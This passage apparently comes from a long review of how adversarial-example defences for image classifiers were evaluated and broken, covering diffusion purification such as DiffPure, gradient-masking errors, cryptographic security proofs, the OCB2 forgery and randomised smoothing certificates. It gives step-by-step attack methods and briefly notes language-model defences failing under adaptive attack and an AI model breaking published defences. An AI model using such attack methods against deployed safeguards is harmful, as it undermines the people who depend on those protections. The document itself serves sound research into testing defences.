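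*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and rebuild an image. For one of them, replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack, which strongly suggests that the gradient had carried no useful information. Another defence, set to produce more realistic images, kept 19.22% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and this robustness seems genuine. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found defences for language models failing under adaptive attack.

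No one has counted what share of recent image defences fail, so it is hard to say whether the problem has become less common. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, presented at ICML in 2026, that robustness to small changes is still "largely unsolved" and that many evaluations lack rigour.

### Why designers are poor attackers of their own work

Carlini writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving* that someone who has spent six months on a defence has "no reason to seriously try and break" it. A successful attack would leave them without a paper to publish.

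This needn't involve dishonesty, because people are better at finding the mistakes that count against them. A designer whose classifier performs badly on ordinary images looks for a bug, but when an attack performs badly, the defence looks strong, as the designer hoped, and the designer stops looking. This may be why Sabre's misplaced BPDA wrapper survived, or at least nothing in the results gave its designers a reason to look for it. The bug in the attack on Ensemble everything everywhere favoured the attackers, and the defence's designer found it.

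Adaptive testing also depends on the tester's skill. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses a separate detector for each label to reject suspicious images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first thought that its designers had done everything right and that it would survive. An attacker only needs to fool the detector for the label that the classifier predicts, but the designers' attack also tried to fool the detectors for other labels, which used up part of the permitted change to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A capable designer or reviewer could easily miss this flaw. Carlini notes that with so many submissions, a few weak defences will get past non-specialist reviewers by luck.

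Cryptographers expect designers to analyse their own schemes but rely mainly on attacks by outsiders. Machine learning researchers have adopted the self-analysis but not the reliance on outside attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, but add that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution. Attackers therefore tend to wait until they can break eight or more in one paper.

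AI may make it easier for outsiders to attack defences. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of a set of real defences, compared with 13% for an older model, and far stronger models exist now.

### What self-evaluation did achieve

The rule did change practice. Designers in 2020 released their code publicly or on request, and most tried to break their own systems. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robustness claimed for some defences but did not eliminate it. They were not trying to bring accuracy under attack down to 0%, and they say some of the techniques may have merit.

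However, the remaining accuracy is less reassuring compared with simpler methods. Mixup Inference kept 43.9%, but its underlying classifier scored 42.5% alone. ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 50% to 32% when combined with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gives over 40%. The second version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training fell from 55% to 37%, also below ordinary adversarial training. In ME-Net's favour, its classifier kept at least 10% accuracy against Tramèr and colleagues' attacks even without the reconstruction step, despite having trained only on damaged and reconstructed images, with no adversarial examples.

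All thirteen defences count as broken under the cryptographers' convention, but the 55% figure was far less misleading than Defense-GAN's 98.9%.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a defence for CLIP, provides an example of a better self-test. It includes a detector, so its designers built an attack that tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, with a weight β on the second goal. Accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% with β = 0, 27.2% with β = 0.1 and 34.7% with β = 1. Too much weight on evading the detector made the attack worse at fooling the classifier. If the designers had tried only β = 1, they could have reported 34.7% and truthfully said that they had run an adaptive attack. They published the lower figure as well, but they tested only three settings, which leaves many others for an outsider to try.

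## Diffusion purification, the successor to Defense-GAN

The best-known purification defence is now DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues cited the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients and tested attacks on their whole system. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any adversarially trained network of the same design in their comparison. Attacks using better gradients have since lowered the figure to about 42%.

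### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from images in many small steps. Image generators start it from pure noise. DiffPure starts it from the submitted image, after adding some noise:

1. Add noise up to a chosen time t*, using x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here x is the submitted image, ε is fresh random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
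2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, which takes about 100 steps on CIFAR-10.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, t* is a tenth of the way to pure noise and α is about 0.9. The image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise typically shifts each colour value by about 40 of the 256 levels, while the attacker may shift each value by at most 8. Nie and colleagues hoped that the noise would wash out the attacker's changes and leave enough of the object for the model to restore. With too much noise, the model may restore a different object.

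But the noise doesn't hide the attack completely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so shifting each by 8 levels makes a change of length 8 × √3,072, or about 443. Random noise spreads over all directions, with a typical size of only about 40 along any one of them. The noisy image therefore still contains a strong trace of the attack. The defence relies on the denoising network to remove that trace, and an attacker can try to fool the network too.

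### Why the gradient was hard to compute

To get the true gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through all 100 steps, each a pass through a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps on a 40-gigabyte graphics card. The added noise also makes the gradient random.

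Nie and colleagues handled the randomness by averaging over 20 draws (EOT) and the memory by using the *adjoint method*, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by an equation. The gradient follows a second equation, which a solver can work through in reverse, recomputing the images instead of storing them. The method is exact for a continuous process, but a computer takes finite steps, so the recomputed images can differ from the originals. The gradient is then that of a slightly different computation. Nie and colleagues noted that the match depends on the solver's numerical error being small.

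They used these gradients in AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, on 512 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which gave the 70.64% robust accuracy. To compare DiffPure with older purifiers, they also ran BPDA with EOT, and DiffPure's robust accuracy under that attack was 81.40%.

Another of their results deserved more suspicion. When they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They credited the randomness with strengthening the defence, but it could also have been interfering with the attack. A similar comparison by Lee and Kim, using better gradients, supports the second explanation. The gap was smaller, with random denoising scoring 44.77% and deterministic denoising 37.15%, and it disappeared with twice as many noising steps.

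### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim used this to build a *surrogate process*, a shortened version of the defence that fits in memory. They computed adversarial images by backpropagating through the surrogate, then tested those images on the full defence. When the full defence fitted in memory, they backpropagated through it directly. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

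| Defence | BPDA | Lee and Kim's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

ADP and GDMP are also diffusion-style purifiers. DISCO isn't a diffusion model, but predicts clean colour values with a different kind of network.

The choice of attack also affected measured robustness. With the same surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend evaluating these defences using PGD with EOT, backpropagating through the full defence if memory allows and otherwise using the surrogate process rather than the adjoint method.

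Their tests also contradicted two earlier conclusions about design. GDMP steers each denoising step towards the submitted image to keep the object recognisable. This guidance made almost no difference under BPDA, but it helped the attacker under PGD with EOT, where GDMP scored 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one kind and 6.88% with another. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found that one such classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier.

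### How BPDA came to hide weaknesses

In 2018, BPDA helped expose defences with useless gradients. A few years later, designers of purifiers used it as their standard adaptive attack, and it overstated the robustness of their defences.

BPDA usually approximates a defence with the identity function, which is close enough to JPEG compression for the attack to work. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents that read web-shop pages, an adaptive attack using BPDA cut accuracy with JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3%. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. The identity function's gradient then has little to do with the purifier's.

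A diffusion purifier usually has a usable gradient, but computing it takes a lot of time and memory. BPDA avoids that computation by substituting a worse gradient, much as the misplaced wrapper did in Sabre. Researchers have kept using BPDA this way despite Chen and colleagues' warning in 2020. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) presents BPDA with EOT as its adaptive attack, citing the time and memory that full gradients need.

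### Errors in the full gradients

Attackers can avoid the memory problem by *checkpointing*, which means saving only the image after each denoising step. During backpropagation, they recompute one step at a time, differentiate it, and discard its intermediate values. This gives the exact gradient but roughly doubles the running time.

Diffusion purification is also easy to evaluate incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in several earlier evaluations, including a rounding error. A common software library stored the time of each step in one number format, while code that recomputed the steps could use another. The differences were tiny but accumulated, and over 100 steps on a test image the error grew as large as the gradient.

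Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random draws can mislead an attack. Kassis and colleagues found a different fault in the DiffHammer code, which computed images with small steps but propagated the gradient as if the steps had been larger. After they corrected this, robust accuracy under the DiffHammer attack fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. These figures use a strict count, in which the attack succeeds if any of ten purified copies is misclassified.

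MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to guide the denoising. That guidance is a gradient, and standard software doesn't differentiate through it by default. The designers' attack therefore had the most serious fault, because it ignored the only route by which the attacker's changes could reach the classifier. They reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing part of the gradient and measured 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, which is worse than DiffPure.

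### One try, ten tries or a vote

Suppose a randomised defence has an 80% chance of labelling an attacked image correctly on each run. It passes a single-run test 80% of the time. If one error in ten runs counts as a break, it passes only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the defender takes a majority vote over ten runs, it passes about 97% of the time.

Much of the disagreement over DiffPure comes from this choice. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, though Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others.

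| Test | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients, average of 50 runs | about 42% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of 128 | 47.72% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, any error in 10 | 17.19% |

The 17.19% figure is right for a spammer who can resubmit the same picture until it gets through, but it overstates the attack's own effect. Kassis and colleagues checked ten copies at every step of the attack and stopped at the first error, whereas they tested each clean image only once. DiffPure mislabels about 11% of clean images on a single run, so some of the errors found during the attack would have happened without it.

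In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) finished the attack and saved the images before averaging the classifier's output over 50 fresh runs. This keeps attacks that succeed by luck from counting against the defence. When they rechecked images made with *DiffAttack* (2023), DiffPure's accuracy rose from the published 46.88% to 61.57%. Their own attack lowered it to about 42%, whereas BPDA, evaluated the same way, left it at 86.08%.

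They also tested an energy-based purifier, which cleans images with 1,500 small random adjustments. Hill had helped design it and in 2021 reported 54.90% accuracy under an attack using BPDA. When they attacked a version with smoother components using exact gradients, its accuracy was 6.08%.

### What survives, compared with adversarial training

The best single estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 42%. Du and colleagues used 510 images, so the sampling error is around four points either way. Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained classifier, with the same type of network and at the same budget, that keeps 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.01% under PGD. That classifier dates from 2021, so newer ones may do better. Lee and Kim's own improved purifier, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times, reached 55.82% in their tests, still below adversarial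 training.

On ImageNet, diffusion purification and adversarial training at first appeared about equally robust. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% accuracy under attack for DiffPure and 39.11% for an adversarially trained network of the same type. Du and colleagues later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22%, though they tested only 100 images.

DiffPure works with an existing classifier without retraining, and averaging 50 runs gave 93.33% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 87.51% for the adversarially trained network. But DiffPure is slow. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, purifying one small image took about five seconds on a powerful graphics card, and a vote over 128 copies took 27 seconds.

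### Attacks outside the budget, and newer defences

Some recent attacks reduce DiffPure's accuracy almost to zero, but under different rules. Kassis and colleagues built a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together so that the noise is less likely to mask the change. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even under a majority vote of 128. The attack limits a score for how different two images look to a person, instead of limiting the change in each colour value to 8/255, so it doesn't refute the original claim. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy fell to 0.78%.

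*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of a VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It needs no access to the defence, unlike the attack on Defense-GAN, which searched the defence's own latent space. It makes images that fool a substitute classifier and relies on the VAE to keep the changes smooth enough to survive purification. Against a group of defences that included DiffPure, it beat earlier transfer attacks by up to 34.3 points. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the one in DiffPure's ImageNet claim, and a penalty enforced it only loosely.

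Later papers test new purifiers in different ways. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's procedure. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges evidence that PGD with EOT is the stronger test, but uses AutoAttack with full gradients for its comparison with adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier withstands the low-frequency attack much better than a version of DiffPure, which scored 0.0%, but it tested only 64 images because of the computation required.

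Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) remove all randomness from purification in *PurSAMERE*. They point to tests in which random purifiers lost most of their accuracy once the attacker knew every random draw. That attacker is stronger than the one requirement 1 specifies, but a deterministic purifier also gives the same answer every time for a given image, so outsiders can check a claim about it without having to agree on how many tries to count.

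### A better test that still fell short

Nie and colleagues met requirement 1 and made a serious attempt at requirement 2. They gave the attacker the whole design and differentiated through the whole defence, which is more than Li and Ji appear to have done. But they mistakenly trusted an approximate gradient when the attack failed.

The designers could have found the problem before posting the paper in May 2022. Checkpointing had existed since 2016, and the surrogate process needs only a shorter run of the same model. By Kassis and colleagues' timings, 100 attack steps with ten draws each take about 28 minutes per image. A trial on 50 images, enough to tell 70% from 45%, would have taken about a day on one graphics card, and Nie and most of the other designers worked at Nvidia, which makes those cards.

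Requirement 3 would have helped with the later confusion, because the budget was exact but the claim didn't specify how many times an attacker could resubmit an image. Requirement 4 would have drawn attention to the limits of the paper's two theorems. One proves that added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but not that they meet by time t*. The other limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one, but that limit is never smaller than the attacker's original change, so it can't show that purification helps.

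Requirement 5 worked, but slowly. Lee and Kim posted their results about ten months after the preprint, when the paper had already appeared at ICML. Other researchers were still correcting the gradients in 2026.

DiffPure is broken by the cryptographers' convention, since its accuracy is nearly 30 points below the claim, but it is a partial success as a defence. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 3%, whereas estimates of DiffPure's accuracy against attacks within its stated budget have stayed between about 39% and 48% since 2023, excluding attackers who can resubmit an image until the defence fails.

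## What a demand for security proofs would have done

Defense-GAN proves a lemma and DiffPure proves two theorems, but none of these results limits what an attacker can achieve. Under requirement 4, cryptographers ask for a reduction, which is a proof that any successful attack, including one nobody has thought of, could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard.

### A reduction worked through

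Let F be a function with a secret key that turns one n-bit block into another, as a block cipher does. Assume that nobody without the key can efficiently tell F from a random function, which gives a fresh random block for each new input and the same block again if the input repeats. To encrypt a one-block message m, the sender draws a random block r and sends

(r, F(r) ⊕ m)

The symbol ⊕ denotes XOR, which compares two blocks bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. XORing with the same block twice restores the original, so the recipient computes F(r) and XORs it with the second part to recover m.

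Suppose an attacker wins the chosen-plaintext game (the "Yes" or "No" game described earlier) with probability ½ + δ. Anyone can then use this attacker to build a test for F:

1. The tester receives a sealed box that contains either F, with its key, or a random function.
2. The tester plays the referee. When the attacker asks for an encryption of m, the tester draws r, feeds it to the box, XORs the output with m, and returns the result along with r.
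3. The attacker names two messages. The tester tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it in the same way, and asks the attacker which it was.
4. If the attacker is right, the tester answers "F". Otherwise the tester answers "random function".

If the box contains F, the attacker is playing the real game and wins with probability ½ + δ. If it contains a random function, a random block that the attacker has never seen normally hides the challenge message. In that case, both messages are equally likely to have produced the ciphertext, so the attacker wins exactly half the time.

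The exception is a repeated r. With q encryptions in total there are fewer than q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of any repeat is below q²/2ⁿ. This gives the bound

δ ≤ Adv(F) + q²/2ⁿ

where Adv(F) is how much more often the tester answers "F" when the box really contains F. For n = 128 and q = 2³², about four billion messages, the collision term is 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. An attacker with even a 1% advantage would therefore have found a real weakness in F. With 64-bit blocks, the same number of messages makes the collision term equal to 1, and the bound is useless.

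The argument does not depend on how the attacker works, so it covers every strategy. It proves only that the encryption scheme adds no serious weakness of its own, not that F is secure.

Trying to write such a proof can also expose a flaw. A designer who fed "Yes" straight into the block cipher would get stuck where the proof needs a fresh random block, because the input is the same every time. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) also say in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that an obstacle in a reduction may show where to attack.

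### OCB2, broken despite its proof

OCB2 is a way of using a block cipher to encrypt a message and attach a *tag*, a check value that lets the recipient detect any change. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. According to the proof, breaking OCB2 with AES would require either a weakness in AES or about 2⁶⁴ blocks of messages. *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (Minematsu, 2018) lists several outside studies of the OCB family, which had made cryptographers strongly believe in its security.

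OCB2 XORs a secret mask into each block before applying the block cipher, E. For every block except the last, it also XORs the mask into the output. Rogaway first proved that these two kinds of masking are safe together if the attacker obeys certain rules, one of which forbids using the same mask for both kinds. He then treated the masked cipher as ideal without checking that an attacker on OCB2 has to obey the rules. An attacker can easily break the rule about reusing a mask, because block 1 has its output masked in a two-block message but not in a one-block message, where it is the last block.

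The forgery that Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found needs only one encrypted message. Let L be the secret value from which OCB2 computes the masks for that message, and let λ be the fixed block that encodes the length of a full block.

1. The attacker gets someone to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is λ and whose second is any known block M₂. The ciphertext blocks are C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ λ) and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ λ).
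2. The attacker sends the recipient a one-block ciphertext, C₁ ⊕ λ, with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.
3. The recipient treats this block as the last one and XORs it with E(2L ⊕ λ), which gives the message 2L ⊕ λ.
4. The recipient computes the correct tag, E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ λ). In OCB2's arithmetic 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L, so this is E(4L ⊕ λ), which equals M₂ ⊕ C₂. The tags match and the recipient accepts a message that nobody sent.

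The forgery always succeeds, whichever block cipher is used. An attacker who sees the decrypted message also learns L, which makes further forgeries possible. Inoue and Minematsu reported the forgeries in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* in October 2018. They believed that OCB2 still kept messages private, but within three weeks two other cryptographers had shown how to decrypt them.

In January 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced that OCB2 "should no longer be used", and ISO/IEC (2020) left it out of the next edition. The proof works with a small repair, which is to mask the output of the last block as well.

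The next version, OCB3, avoids this attack, but its proof also had a hidden condition. Liénardy and Lafitte, in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, found that one lemma excludes a block cipher input that the specification allows. This input arises when the *nonce*, a number the sender must use only once, is shorter than six bits. According to the theorem, a single forgery attempt should succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹²¹, but with an empty nonce it succeeds one time in eight. Users who follow the usual advice to choose 12-byte nonces are safe.

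### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had been criticising security proofs for more than a decade when OCB2 was broken. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-proof style often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to "confusing and misleading" papers. Their 2019 survey divides a security proof into the description of the system, the definition of security, the assumptions and the proof itself, and gives examples of failures in each.

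One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve and the owner checks that both display the same six-digit number. In a proof published in 2009, the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended only on the first. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could change the second coordinates in transit without altering the displayed number. A quarter of the time, both devices then chose a key that the attacker knew.

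Koblitz and Menezes also list ten major proofs that contained errors, seven of them published at the two leading cryptography conferences. One error went unnoticed for seven years. They blame deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. They still think proofs are useful, because writing one forces designers to be precise and a proof rules out some kinds of attack. But they would rather call a proof an "argument", because people are more likely to question an argument.

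In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), a reply to their original article, the theoretical cryptographer Oded Goldreich argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline, because attackers act after the design is finished and use methods the designer did not expect. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide. A proof also lets people judge a simple assumption, such as that some function is hard to reverse, which they can do more reliably than judging a complicated system.

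OCB2 is evidence both for and against demanding proofs. Its proof gave people false confidence for fourteen years, and Minematsu concluded that checking by third parties matters even more than the quality of the proof. But Inoue and Minematsu found the attack by rereading the proof for educational purposes. They noticed a small gap, tried to repair it because they believed OCB2 was secure, and ended up with forgeries. The proof contained a specific wrong step that readers could find. A designer who reports only that attacks failed gives readers much less to check.

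### What a certificate covers

Nobody has shown that fooling an ordinary image classifier requires solving a standard hard problem. Researchers who want guarantees therefore use a *certificate*, which is a proof that a particular classifier gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of one particular image.

A certificate is stronger than a reduction in that it doesn't depend on any problem being hard, but it is much narrower. The reduction above covers every message and every efficient attacker, whereas a certificate must be computed separately for each image and applies only within its stated distance. It guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. Evaluators therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which they can prove that no change within the budget alters the label.

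Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. A correct certificate doesn't depend on an attack failing, so gradient masking can't inflate certified accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

Most methods of certifying neural networks work only on fairly small ones. *Randomised smoothing* works with a network of any size. Other researchers had introduced it before *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed it exactly. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

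Suppose the ordinary classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda". If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d too. How far must the cloud move before "panda" could lose its majority?

The 90% is all that is known about the classifier, so the proof has to assume the worst arrangement of labels. In that arrangement, the other 10% of the cloud lies at the far end in the direction of the attack, where shifting the cloud increases that share the most. The boundary is then a flat surface at right angles to the attack, so only position along that direction matters.

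Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. With a share p of the copies labelled "panda", the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the attack, the share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

which exceeds one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two labels, let p_A be the share of the most common label and p_B the share of the runner-up. The certified radius is

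R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter the answer. For example, changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by almost 3 of the 256 levels each would leave the answer the same. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the shares alone.

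In practice nobody can compute the shares exactly, so the evaluator typically classifies 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious estimate. This leaves a chance, usually 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius at σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy was 49% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12% for a budget of 3.

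### Certified accuracy beside measured accuracy

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives figures for a comparison with adversarial training. The last measured figure in the table is for the 2021 classifier that Lee and Kim compared with DiffPure.

| Images and budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy measured under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
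| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 39% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 33% | 63% |

These results date from 2019 to 2021, so newer classifiers may do better on both measures. The two columns also describe different networks, so the true accuracy of a single network may not lie between them. On CIFAR-10, a designer who insisted on a certificate had to accept about half the accuracy that adversarial training appeared to give. Some of that loss probably came from training the network to be certifiable, and some from certificates that understated its robustness.

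### Certificates that rounding breaks

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-pixel classifier that exploits the difference. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, it returns 1 for nearly all noisy copies of a pixel with brightness 210/255, because the computer has already rounded them in a compatible way, but for only 46% of noisy copies of a black pixel. The standard procedure certifies that the label stays the same within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the black pixel, which is only 0.82 away, gets the other label.

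Voráček and Hein extended the trick to a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes merged into two. It gets 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an inspection if it knew the test images. For honestly trained classifiers, they found almost no difference between the usual certificates and those from a corrected procedure, which takes hardly any longer to run on images.

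Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked ordinary models certified by other methods. They moved the image towards the nearest boundary until the change was almost as large as the certified radius, then tried neighbouring values that differed only in the last few digits. They found adversarial examples inside the radius for up to 15% of images on an MNIST neural network and up to 23% on a linear classifier. These rates fell, but not to zero, when they also accounted for rounding in the measured size of the change. Some violations were as small as the thirteenth decimal place, too small for PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack to find.

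An error in the thirteenth decimal place hardly matters to a user, but by the cryptographers' convention it still refutes the certificate. Jin and colleagues also show that subtracting a small amount from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error can grow with the size of the model and the number of features. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each rounded number could represent.

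### A proof that screens claims about detectors

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Florian Tramèr, who also led the 2020 study that broke thirteen defences, later proved that rejecting such images is about as hard as labelling them correctly, although it looks easier. His result ignores differences in computing time and allows a factor of two in the size of the perturbation.

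Take a detector that is robust within a distance ε. It accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and for any altered version within ε it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust within ε/2:

1. Given an image x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, run the detector. If it accepts x′, return its label.
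2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly.

Error-correcting codes use the same idea. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a recipient can detect up to two flipped bits and correct one by choosing the nearer valid message.

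The search would take far too long with a real neural network, so nobody can use the resulting classifier, but the construction is useful for checking claims. If a detector's designers claim 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, they are implicitly claiming that a slow classifier could reach 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier reached about 79%. Unlimited computing time might make such a classifier possible, but Tramèr points to evidence that robust accuracy is limited by a shortage of training data rather than computation, and the construction uses no additional data.

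Tramèr applied this check to fourteen published detectors. For twelve of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any then known. The claimed accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was at least 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies 75% classification accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was said to withstand changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The gap was smaller for one detector, whose claimed results implied 7% where the best classifier reached 5%.

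Certified defences, whose figures don't depend on the strength of an attack, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The check needs no attack, code or access to the model. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the nine ICLR 2018 defences, fails it because its reported results on MNIST imply at least 99% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 72%. But passing the check proves little, since adaptive attacks had already completely defeated The Odds are Odd, one of the two detectors that passed.

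### What requirement 4 would have blocked

If conferences had required a proof of robustness, they would have blocked every masked defence in this history. None of the nine ICLR 2018 papers had a proof, so the rule would have rejected them all, including the two based on adversarial training whose claims held up. Tramèr calls adversarial training the only empirical defence that has stood the test of time, so rejecting those two papers would have been a serious loss, even though the rule would also have kept out the other seven.

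Designers could not simply have added the missing proofs, because in 2017 nobody had a certified defence for ImageNet, and certification on smaller images required restricted networks. Cryptographers don't always require proofs either. AES has no security reduction, and people trust it because years of public attacks have failed to break it.

A conference could have applied requirement 4 more loosely, by asking designers to attempt a proof and report where they got stuck. A designer who attempted one for random resizing could have found the problem without running an attack. Smoothing has a guarantee because the noisy copies of an image overlap with those of a slightly altered image, so the classifier's answers on one set limit its answers on the other. Random resizing turns an image into one of 12,528 versions, and an altered image generally gives 12,528 different ones, so good results on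 the first set guarantee nothing about the second.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a defence is weak, since adversarial training has no guarantee either. Defense-GAN openly presented its central claim as a hypothesis, and ICLR still accepted it. Reviewers would still have needed a competent attack to distinguish the gradient-masking defences from adversarial training.

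## Tests that authors and reviewers could run before publication

Since 2020 researchers have built tests that need little skill in designing attacks, and have run them on defences that were already published. The results are the most direct evidence of what a check before publication would have found. But most of these tests did not exist when the defences of 2015 to 2018 were published, so authors and reviewers could not have used them.

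### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. The user supplies a classifier and a perturbation budget but doesn't need to tune anything. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. This guards against the badly chosen steps that flattered Ensemble Diversity. The first version uses cross-entropy, the usual loss computed after the softmax. The second uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

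DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

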